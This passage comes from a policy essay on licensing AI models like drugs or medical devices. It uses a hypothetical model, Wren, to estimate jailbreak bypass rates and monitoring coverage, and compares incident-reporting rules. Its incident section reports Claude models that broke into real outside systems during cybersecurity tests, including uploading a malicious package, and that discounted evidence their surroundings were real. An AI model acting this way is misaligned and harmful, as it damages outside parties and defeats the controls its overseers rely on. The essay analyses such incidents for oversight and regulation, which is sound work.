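- Several companies may share the work of training, adapting and selling a model.

The second of these is probably the most damaging to a drug-style system. A drug trial compares treated and untreated patients on an endpoint, such as how many are alive after a year. Nobody can give only half the world access to Wren and compare the number of outbreaks in each half. A regulator would have to approve the model based on proxies, such as how long testers take to find a jailbreak, and on expert judgment about what those proxies imply.

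The third can support either side. If a risk spreads to outsiders, ordinary customers have little reason to demand protection against it, which strengthens the case for a public authority. But one country's approval would give limited protection if attackers could use a model from another country.

A slow review could also delay useful models and safety fixes, and large companies could afford it more easily than small ones. A regulator that relied on companies for its experts might become too sympathetic to them. To limit these problems, a regulator could borrow from device regulation by reviewing more dangerous capabilities more heavily and approving routine classifier repairs in advance. A licence should still not be treated as proof of safety, because AI devices have reached the market without clinical validation and then needed recalls.

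Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from other forms of regulation and improving the tests first, rather than concluding that approval is impossible. Their advice on the details is sensible, but it should not become a reason to wait for perfect tests. Wren's developer has to use the same imperfect evidence that a regulator would see to decide whether to release the model. The strongest part of the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal is that doubt should count against release, and a regulator could adopt that rule before it could estimate the risk precisely.

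Approval at the point of sale would also miss any risk that arises before then. Anthropic discovered this kind of risk in 2026, when its models caused trouble during testing.

### Incidents that should reopen a file

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

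For a device maker, this would be a field finding that requires reopening the file. There were two failures. The test environment was not isolated, so a control that everyone assumed was in place was missing. The models also continued when they had reason to stop, so their caution was not an effective second control. Correcting the network settings would fix only the first failure. The team would also have to check other test environments for the same fault, raise its estimate of how often a model continues when it has reason to stop, and reconsider any entry that relied on the model's caution to reduce risk.

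Whether a company has to report an incident like this depends on how the law defines one.

| Rules | What companies must report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US device rules for manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them if they happened again | 30 days, or five working days when urgent action is needed to protect the public |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious damage to health | 15 days, 10 for a death, and two for the most widespread incidents |
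| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, mostly ones involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The American device rules have an advantage here because they cover malfunctions that haven't hurt anyone yet. If a pump's clamp sticks during a check with no patient connected, the manufacturer may still have to report it. AI rules that apply only after an injury would miss many break-ins like Anthropic's, even though other developers could learn from them. A reporting rule for AI should therefore cover the failure of an important safeguard when a repeat could plausibly cause serious harm. It should also let companies report working attacks confidentially, since these shouldn't be published.

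### Why misuse is harder to trace

Anthropic could investigate its four incidents because it ran the tests and could examine what the models had done. Misuse by a member of the public is much harder to trace. After an outbreak, investigators would have to work out that it was deliberate, find the person responsible, and then learn which tools that person had used. By then, the company might have deleted the conversation. If the model had open weights, the conversation might never have passed through any company's computers.

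Even a complete record might not establish the cause. The attacker may have used Wren, a competitor's model, two textbooks and a friend's advice, and investigators would have to judge what would have happened without Wren's answer. The cause is rarely so uncertain when a pump delivers ten times the intended dose.

Suppose investigators would connect one outbreak in 20 with Wren, and the company would act after the first connection. By the formula for injuries before action, there would be 20 outbreaks on average before the company acted, which would take about 95 years at the shared-bypass rate of 0.21 harms a year. The company therefore can't rely on a count of harms for any of its evidence.

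It could instead look for hazardous situations, in which users have already obtained the answer, but the FDA's idea of reviewing samples would work poorly here. If Wren handled a million exchanges a day and specialists read 10,000 a week at random, they would read one exchange in 700. With 104 successful attempts a year, each in a single exchange, they would come across one about every seven years, and they would still have to recognize it despite its disguise. Random samples are good for finding common errors, such as bad advice about doses, but to find rare attacks staff need to search selectively, for instance by looking for old conversations that resemble a newly discovered bypass.

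Suppose a selective search finds one successful attempt in 20. The company would then discover the bypass after about 20 successes, or roughly ten weeks. Before it filtered Wren's training data, the company assumed that one success in 500 leads to harm, so it would expect 0.04 harms from those 20 successes, four times its limit for a whole year. With the filtered model, it estimates that one success in 20,000 leads to harm, so it would expect 0.001. The company could therefore leave some weaknesses in the classifier for monitoring to find, but only if it had shown before release that the filter works.
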